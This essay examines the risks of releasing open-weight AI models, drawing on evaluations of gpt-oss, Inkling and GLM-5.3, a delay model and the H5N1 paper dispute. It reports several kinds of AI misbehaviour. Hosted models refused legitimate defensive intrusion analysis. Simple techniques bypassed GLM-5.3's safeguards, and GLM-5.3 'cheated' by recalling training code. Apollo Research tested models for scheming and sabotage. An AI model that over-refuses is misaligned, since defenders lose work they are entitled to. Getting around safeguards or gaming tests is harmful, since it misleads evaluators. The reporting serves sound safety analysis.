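The hacking results were more clearly reassuring. Extra training hardly improved the model, which mostly failed for mundane reasons such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through public code in private might manage that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on someone else's network probably couldn't.

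In biology, the TroubleshootingBench result deserves more weight than the others. Scientists with doctorates wrote its questions from procedures they had used in their own labs that weren't available online, so a model can't do well by remembering a web page. Even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the other open models by more than chance would explain. That is decent evidence of a real but small increase, though the model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.

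The study's two main weaknesses bias its results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its open rivals, so they compared the worst case for one model with the ordinary versions of the others, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a well-funded attacker might have made the model more dangerous than they did. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although outside groups commented on the work.

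They also found discouraging evidence about filtering training data, a popular safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This doesn't show that thorough filtering fails, since much of the data remained. But a developer can't assume that some filtering has lowered the risk without testing the model.

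### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the same approach in 2026 for two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that a model can add risk without being more capable if it makes a harmful ability easier to use. Inkling handles images and sound as well as text and is easy to customise, so the company considered those features too.

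Thinking Machines' internal tests covered the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The tests also covered a wide range of ordinary misuse and compared harmful requests with similar but innocent ones, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models.

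Four outside organisations had early access to the models. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Scale AI for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users such as children and people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research tested whether the models would scheme, sabotage work or recognise that they were being tested. None found that Inkling had a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

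Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. This was a milder test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not to get better at biology or hacking, so its result is weaker evidence of what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve.

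The conclusion that Inkling added little is plausible, given that stronger models were already downloadable. But the post gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models, so readers can't tell whether "in line with" means slightly below or slightly above the best open model. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, published enough for a sceptic to find the awkward result on TroubleshootingBench.

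### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The models in both of those releases were less capable than the best closed models and close to existing open ones. GLM-5.3 was a harder case because Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for safety checks, according to KrASIA. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

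*不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports two main hacking scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Z.ai presented these abilities as useful for defence. Since GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai and more than ten security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and had begun reporting them to be fixed.

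Anthropic published its own tests a month after the weights came out, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which in April Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release and had given only to selected defenders. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks and Mythos Preview 56, according to 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*. Chance could easily produce a gap of six. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown flaw in a web browser, and confirmed in an isolated system that an attack through it would work.

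Anthropic's figure of 50 successes in 410 attempts (12%) shouldn't be compared directly with Z.ai's 54.4% on the same benchmark, because Anthropic counted only complete attacks and Z.ai probably gave credit for partial progress.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai's release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

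Z.ai doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but it had already conceded part of this in August. According to 证券时报, the company had built three layers of protection. It screened requests to its hosted service, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Z.ai said at the time that only the refusal training would still work once the weights were public. Anthropic found that layer easy to get around, so an attacker wouldn't even need to retrain the model.

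Anthropic sells competing models, so independent results are especially useful. CAISI found in mid-September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, according to Fasano and colleagues. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

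The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents and required several steps that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

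When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in well-known public code, the model often recalled the original code from its training and could compare the two versions. Recalled code played a part in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, and Irregular had seen closed models do this too. A high score on familiar software may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in private code it has never seen. This is a reason to be cautious about scores like the 84.5% on CyberGym, though Irregular ran a different test. It casts less doubt on the simulated attacks, where the model had to get through a network and not just recognise a change.

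Z.ai and Anthropic largely agree about what GLM-5.3 can do, which Z.ai advertised, but they compare it with different models. Z.ai compared it with the best closed models to show that it was competitive. Anthropic compared it with a model that Anthropic itself had decided to restrict. That comparison shows that GLM-5.3 reached a level one company considered dangerous, but doesn't by itself show how much the release added. A better way to measure that is to compare GLM-5.3 with what attackers could already download. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on turning flaws into attacks, and CAISI ranked it first among open models, presumably including Kimi K3. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling merely matched existing open models. GLM-5.3 went beyond them, though it is less clear how far it surpassed Kimi K3.

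Measuring the benefits of publication also means counting only what defenders can do with the weights that they couldn't do through vetted access. Z.ai and its partners had found the 2,436 flaws by 14 August, two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights became public. That work is good evidence for giving defenders access to capable models, but not for publishing this one. Hugging Face's investigation in July shows that the added benefit of publication can be considerable, but nobody has measured it for GLM-5.3.

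*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that the release lent credibility to both sides of the argument about open models. That describes the debate fairly, but the evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of marginal risk. That evidence doesn't show that publication did more harm than good, since none of these tests measured real attacks or real repairs.

### When small steps add up

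Even careful estimates of marginal risk can mislead when many developers release models in turn. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5% compared with the models already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. The risk grows by 63% after ten releases (1.05^10 is about 1.63) and by 165% after twenty, though nobody approved an increase of that size. Each 5% increase is also larger than the one before, so the tenth release adds almost 8% of the original risk.

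Wallace and colleagues say in their assessment of gpt-oss that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release adds much.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. The margins of error on some of OpenAI's tests were several percentage points wide, so a developer whose model is slightly more dangerous than the last one may find no clear difference. The next developer can compare its model with that one and find no clear difference either. Each could report honestly that its model was comparable to existing ones, even if the tenth was obviously more dangerous than the first.

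The unilateralist's curse also affects the baseline of what is already available. If the most optimistic of ten developers makes the mistake of publishing a model, the other nine can then truthfully say that publishing something similar would add little.

Open models have changed quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In August 2025, gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13. The tests were different, so the figures don't measure the exact increase, but a developer who updated its baseline with each release would have used very different baselines at the two dates. GLM-5.3 was itself a large step, so the change didn't all come from small steps.

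One remedy is for developers to measure every release against the tools available on a fixed date, and to agree on a limit for the total increase. If the limit were 25% and each release added 5% to the one before, the fourth release would bring the total to 22% and the fifth would exceed the limit. This method shows the accumulated risk, but it becomes less useful for individual decisions over time. A model released today could look alarming compared with the tools of 2023 even if people could already download ten equally capable ones. Defences also change, so a capability that was dangerous on the chosen date may now be fairly harmless.

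Another remedy is an absolute threshold, a level of capability at which a developer won't publish a model, or won't do so without further safeguards, whatever others have released. According to Zhang, many leading companies have adopted such policies since a 2024 summit in Seoul, usually with thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and hacking. In principle, these thresholds don't move when a rival publishes a model. But OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", meaning help they wouldn't otherwise have. If the company counts existing open models as help that novices already have, the baseline will still shift as rivals publish. Developers should therefore state what they assume people have without the model, such as textbooks and an internet search.

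Developers must also be able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, told Canadian legislators the same month that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that publishes any model its tests don't prove dangerous will therefore sometimes publish one that has crossed the threshold, but waiting for proof of safety may mean never publishing a capable model.

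People who favour open release have a good reply to both remedies. If equally capable models are already public, withholding one more won't remove them and will only deprive people of its advantages, such as a lower price or support for their language. On this view, the accumulated risk may be regrettable, but it results from past decisions and shouldn't affect the next one.

This is right about a model that adds nothing, and it is why a developer shouldn't withhold a model merely because the total risk is high. The argument is much weaker for a model that adds 5%, since withholding that model prevents the 5%, along with any later releases that would have used it as their baseline. A high total risk can also make the same increase in capability more harmful. If defenders are already struggling to repair flaws as fast as attackers find them, a slightly better hacking tool may do more damage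 than it would have a year earlier.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a developer can prevent by withholding a model. A fixed baseline or an absolute threshold is more useful for deciding when the developer should stop relying on its own estimate, test more thoroughly and warn the people who would have to defend against the model. The argument that the risk is already present applies only to models people can already download. If a rival is expected to release a similar model in three months, attackers don't have it yet, and defenders could use those months to prepare.

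## Working out whom withholding would delay

A developer that keeps a model private delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through a middleman. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't do any of this. Withholding the model could therefore delay the agency less than the volunteer, who would have used it to find and fix flaws.

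Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, as Commey stresses, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to publish. But it does separate several arguments about delay that people often confuse.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who would use a dual-use model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic misusers don't look for one, and act only when misuse takes little money or effort. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations who would use the model for protection.

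The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, usually on its own servers. It can open a defender-first window, giving the model to selected defenders before publishing it. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. Safeguards deter some casual misusers, even though a skilled user can strip them out and Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will. They also get in the way of some legitimate work. In Commey's baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection defenders would otherwise produce by 13%.

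If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each wait for a substitute that is good enough for the task. Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate, λ, at which it finds one. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). The rates for separate routes to a substitute are added together. If adversaries have a rate of 0.30 for theft and 0.65 for a rival's release, their total rate is 0.95 and their average wait is about 13 months. The developer can do little about the rival's release, but making theft impossible would lengthen the average wait to about 18 months.

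### Who gains most from a release

Commey's baseline rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. A year after a decision to withhold, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunistic misusers would have gained almost 100 points, because they would hardly ever have found a substitute.

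The date at which one makes the comparison matters a lot:

| Time since the decision | Points added for adversaries | Points added for defenders | Points added for opportunistic misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79 | 84 | Nearly 100 |
| 1 year | 39 | 50 | Nearly 100 |
| 2 years | 15 | 25 | Nearly 100 |

In the first few months, release helps adversaries and defenders about equally. It helps defenders more only later, once many adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. The baseline gap is also modest, since at these rates defenders would still find a substitute before adversaries about 42% of the time.

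These figures measure access but don't measure how useful the model is to each group. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Multiplying these values by the one-year gains gives 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, which are nearly equal.

If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries, the result reverses. When adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 82 points for adversaries after a year and 22 for defenders, or 3.7 times as much for adversaries. This could well be the situation when large banks, which can buy access to several leading hosted models, face a criminal gang whose accounts the providers keep closing. The result can also reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders,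 but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, and release still adds slightly more to their capability than to the defenders'.

Whether withholding a model mostly hurts defenders may depend on the capability. A developer who makes this claim has to say which defenders it means, because a bank and a volunteer have very different alternatives to the model.

### The threshold above which release wins

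The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less extra harm a release causes by giving them the model. In a simplified version of the model, Commey holds everything else fixed and asks how high the adversaries' rate must be before open release beats controlled access. The answer is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate for later harms. Commey sets it at 0.35, so a harm a year away counts about 70% as much as one today. θ is the share of the adversaries' use of the model, with later use discounted, that would have to happen anyway for release to break even. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, and release is better if adversaries would wait less than about three years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.75, the average wait must be less than about 11 months, and if θ is 0.9, less than about four months.

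The threshold exists only if θ lies between zero and one. If θ is above one, opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses would do so much harm that withholding is better even if adversaries could get a substitute tomorrow. If θ is below zero, the benefits are so large that release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. In both cases, how quickly adversaries could get one doesn't affect the choice, though much of the public argument is about it.

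Models that help amateurs make biological weapons may belong in the first category. A 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, estimates that publishing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The estimate compares publishing with a world where nobody has published such a model and hosted ones have strong safeguards. Amateurs have few other routes in that world, so withholding would stop many of them. Based on these direct effects alone, the post concludes that open release is harmful.

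Its author still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open models help outside researchers work on preventing an AI takeover, which the author considers about 30% likely. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a developer could provide most of that benefit by publishing a small model. The author admits being very uncertain about both sides of the calculation, and it is uncomfortable that a decision involving so many expected deaths depends on a guess about which models researchers use.

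### What the simulation found

Commey then ran a fuller version, in which harm grows faster than the gap between attackers and defenders. At the baseline, a defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third, and release with minimal safeguards comes last by a wide margin.

To see how much this depends on the inputs, Commey varied 13 of them together across 2,048 settings and recorded the best policy in each. A second run used wider ranges.

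| Policy | Share of settings it wins | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 44% | 33% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31% | 24% |
| Controlled access | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | 7% | 11% |

Controlled access is the best option in only 8% of settings with the narrower ranges, and in four times that share with the wider ones. Only the choice of ranges differs between the two versions. Commey warns against reading the shares as probabilities, and the 44% is not evidence that open release is usually best.

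In the simulation, the level of opportunistic misuse has the largest effect on how often controlled access wins. It wins in 2.5% of settings when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38% when misuse is in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes has a weaker effect, with controlled access winning in 25% of settings in the slowest quarter and 13% in the fastest. A developer that estimates only what hostile states can already do may therefore be studying a less important group than opportunistic misusers.

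Commey varies the size of the everyday benefits that open release has over controlled access, such as privacy and local control, but always assumes the same ranking of the policies. This assumption, which Commey calls the most consequential structural one, tilts the results towards openness. Someone who thinks hosted access already provides most of those benefits should give controlled access a larger share of them. The discount rate also stays at 0.35 throughout, which gives little weight to misuse many years after a release.

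Better simulations wouldn't help much without better inputs. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders of different kinds need, at what cost, and whether they may legally use what they find
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having working protection in place
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
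- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether a model is cheaper to turn to attack or to defence
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how quickly a defender can get an exception, and whether sensitive data can stay on the defender's machines

On the last point, hosted models refused to analyse an intrusion for Hugging Face in July. This is one case, and nobody knows how typical it was.

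### What researchers have measured

A related measure is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

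In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171, though some scores rest on only a few tests. The October estimate doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind since July, because Epoch AI counted back from October, about a month and a half after GLM-5.3's weights came out, whereas AISI compared release dates. By AISI's method, Epoch AI's estimate would be about five months.

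*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag for general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

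Such figures could mislead if put straight into Commey's model, because benchmark lag can be longer or shorter than the time to a substitute. An average wait of five and a half months would mean a rate of about 2.2 a year, more than twice the baseline for adversaries. Withholding would then make little difference after a year, when about 89% of people would have a substitute anyway.

The measured lag between closed and open models can be too short because it is counted from the closed model's public release. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, points out that American companies tend to hold their models for months before release, while Chinese developers keep improving theirs in that time. A company deciding whether to publish a model it has just finished may therefore be further ahead of the open models than the charts suggest. An open model with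 a similar score may also have a weakness that matters to an attacker. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but in the simulated attack it kept pace only through the first 11 steps and then stalled.

The lag can overstate how long withholding would delay an adversary, who might steal the weights or get around a hosted model's safeguards instead of waiting for an open release. Many attackers also don't need the best model. If last year's open model is good enough for a fraudster, withholding a new one doesn't delay the fraudster.

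Commey's argument depends on whether adversaries or defenders wait longer for a substitute, which even an accurate estimate of the lag would not show. Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, which fits theft better than a rival's publication, because an open release reaches both groups on the same day. If both mostly rely on the next open model, withholding delays them by about the same time, and any difference comes from private routes to a substitute and from how quickly each group can start using a downloaded model. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a small hospital could download the model and still be unable to use it.

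Attackers and defenders both have to do further work to use a model well. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for only about $1,000 per attack. But an attacker still has to lure people to a hostile web page, as Lambert notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

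Lambert uses GLM-5.3 to argue that publishing Claude Mythos Preview in April would have sped up cyberattacks without causing a disaster. GLM-5.3 reached about the same level of hacking ability less than five months later, and Lambert saw little public evidence of great harm in the first month after its release. By late October, after a wave of critical software flaws had come to light, Lambert still largely held this view but was more nervous about it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the delay gave defenders months to prepare, which may partly explain the mild aftermath of GLM-5.3.

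### When a rival has released, or soon will

Developers often justify a release by saying that others will publish a similar model anyway. This argument is strongest when a rival has already published one, because withholding the model then keeps nothing from adversaries and very little from opportunistic misusers.

The argument is weaker when the substitute is private. Commey considers a state that already has an equivalent model, perhaps through theft. Withholding still keeps the model from opportunistic misusers, who can't use the state's copy, though it doesn't reduce what the state can do. Release is then better only if the yearly benefits, including better defence, exceed the yearly harm from added misuse by more than ρ times the one-time loss from irreversibility. With ρ at 0.35, release would need a net gain of more than 3.5 units a year to outweigh an irreversible loss of 10 units.

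Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, applies the argument to countries. Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up open models, Chinese ones would still spread and might be more dangerous, so the US government should pay American companies to develop safer ones. This is a decent case for open American models that match what people can already download, but not for publishing a company's best closed model, which would give everyone an ability that no open model yet has.

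If the rival's release is only a prediction, the developer should account for the chance that it is wrong. For example, if there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes an equal model in three months and a 20% chance that nobody does for two years, withholding delays public access by 7.2 months on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24). Two-thirds of that delay comes from the less likely case, so a developer that plans only for the likely one will greatly underestimate what withholding can achieve. The developer may also have commercial reasons to want the prediction to be true. And if several developers each publish because they expect the others to, they can cause a release that none of them would have made first.

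The rival is now often Chinese, so the prediction depends partly on the Chinese government. Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but had not decided whether to. Open models bring those companies attention and investment, and they undercut expensive American products. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests might change the policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely.

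Chinese officials had already discussed limiting overseas access to the country's top AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

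Under China's draft, foreigners could keep using a Chinese model through a website or API (*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026), while the government would oversee transfers of the model itself. The US government had gone further in June, when it required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. China's draft would at least apply before a company publishes the weights.

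A general halt looks unlikely soon. Within a week of the proposal, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out less than two weeks later, during the public comment period. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. Officials seem more likely to block one especially dangerous model, so the argument that "China will release it anyway" is least reliable for the most dangerous models, where it matters most.

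Even if all open releases in China stopped, the developer would not be the only source of open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models in December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been about six months instead of three. Withholding would then cause a longer delay, but people would still get a comparable model before long if Amazon and others kept publishing.

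A developer that expects a rival to release a model can wait. It can still publish if the rival does, having lost a few months of benefits. If the rival never releases, waiting has prevented an irreversible release based on a wrong forecast. Commey recommends stating in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a large fall in the cost of running a model. Waiting mainly hurts defenders who have no comparable model. The developer can reduce this harm by giving them hosted access, or a vetted copy to run on their own machines when hosted safeguards block their work.

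## Pausing for a ruling: the bird-flu papers of 2011 to 2013

Waiting also gives other people time to advise on whether to publish at all. Two teams of virologists waited for such advice after they made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed nearly 60% of those known to have caught it, and until these experiments nobody was sure that it could spread easily among mammals. The results gave health officials a reason to prepare for a pandemic, but someone might also have been able to use them to start one.

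The moratorium that followed covered only experiments, though people often describe it as a moratorium on the papers. The journals held back the papers because governments and their advisers were still reviewing them. Both papers came out months before the moratorium ended.

| Date | The papers | The experiments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | US advisers recommend withholding details, and the journals wait | No formal pause |
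| 20 January 2012 | Still waiting | 39 researchers begin a 60-day pause |
| 16–17 February | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favours full publication later | The same meeting extends the pause |
| 30 March | The US advisers recommend publishing both papers | Pause continues |
| 20 April | The US government agrees | Pause continues |
| 27 April | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence | Pause continues |
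| May and June | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper, then *Science* publishes Fouchier's | Pause continues |
| January 2013 | Already public | Researchers end the pause |

### The advice to withhold details

Fouchier made the first decision himself. In September 2011 he described the results at a flu conference in Malta, leaving out some details, and at about the same time submitted a manuscript to *Science*. According to his team's account in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), the team had consulted collaborators, the conference organisers and staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded both projects. Kawaoka submitted a manuscript to *Nature*.

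The manuscripts then reached the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department. Ehrlich (2014) recounts in *H5N1* that the department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what to do. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member of this board, which advises the US government on dual-use research (research that can serve both protection and deliberate harm). Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the NSABB had no legal authority to stop a paper or change it.

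The board received the papers in October and had to work fast. In November its members agreed unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, but they were split on whether to allow redacted versions, according to the acting chair's written evidence, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim, 2012). A majority favoured redaction, and on 20 December the board publicly recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members mainly feared deliberate misuse, but they also worried that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely.

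The health department agreed and passed the advice to the researchers and journals, telling them it was not binding. It also said the government was setting up a secure system to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them. The system did not exist yet, but Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals had agreed in principle to redact the papers only if the government provided it.

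### The pause on experiments

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would suspend some of their H5N1 research for 60 days. They would not do experiments likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. According to Epstein, they still defended the work as safe and important, but acknowledged the intense public debate and wanted time to find solutions.

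No rule required the researchers to stop. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the work, later said he had encouraged them to. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause too, which presumably made it harder for laboratories that depended on their money to continue.

The NSABB had discussed a moratorium on broadly communicating the results of such experiments until scientists agreed on how to balance academic freedom and public safety. The researchers instead paused the experiments themselves. The pause reduced the chance of a laboratory accident and of still more dangerous results, but it did not protect the details already in the two manuscripts. It was also much easier to reverse than publication, because a laboratory can resume work after stopping for a year.

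### The Geneva meeting

In mid-February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Fauci, the NSABB's chair Paul Keim, journal editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

They concluded that redaction would not work for these papers. The WHO's report on the meeting, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists the practical problems. Somebody would have to decide who qualified for the details and which organisation would control access. That organisation would have to send the details securely to laboratories and health agencies in many countries, under different national laws, and keep them confidential. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out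 the missing details, because the methods were not new.

US policy had no obvious place for a halfway option either. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a presidential directive from 1985 left basic research either open or classified, and the government could hardly classify work that scientists had done in the open. The papers were also no longer strictly secret. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the experiments should never have received funding, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen them.

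The meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. It also extended the pause on experiments without setting an end date. Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

The participants had no more power over the journals than the NSABB had, and the US government had not changed its position. But their view had an immediate effect. The Los Angeles Times' *WHO on bird flu research* reported that the editor of *Science* had dropped a plan to print a redacted version of Fouchier's paper in mid-March.

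Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected that "How safe is safe enough?" is a question about values for society to answer, and that the experts in Geneva had a stake in the result. His objection is strong against treating the meeting as a verdict on whether the risk was acceptable, but weaker against what the participants said about redaction, since people who run flu laboratories and journals are well placed to know whether they could share details confidentially. The WHO had asked them to find practical solutions and leave the wider social questions for later meetings with broader participation.

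### Why the board changed its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the editor of *Science* said that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses directly into their windpipes. Many people had believed that it also killed ferrets that caught it from one another.

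The benefits also looked larger than they had in November. The board saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which suggested the papers could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Kawaoka thought a better understanding of these benefits had influenced the decision. A new US policy on reviewing dual-use research, issued during the meeting, partly reassured members that officials would catch similar projects earlier.

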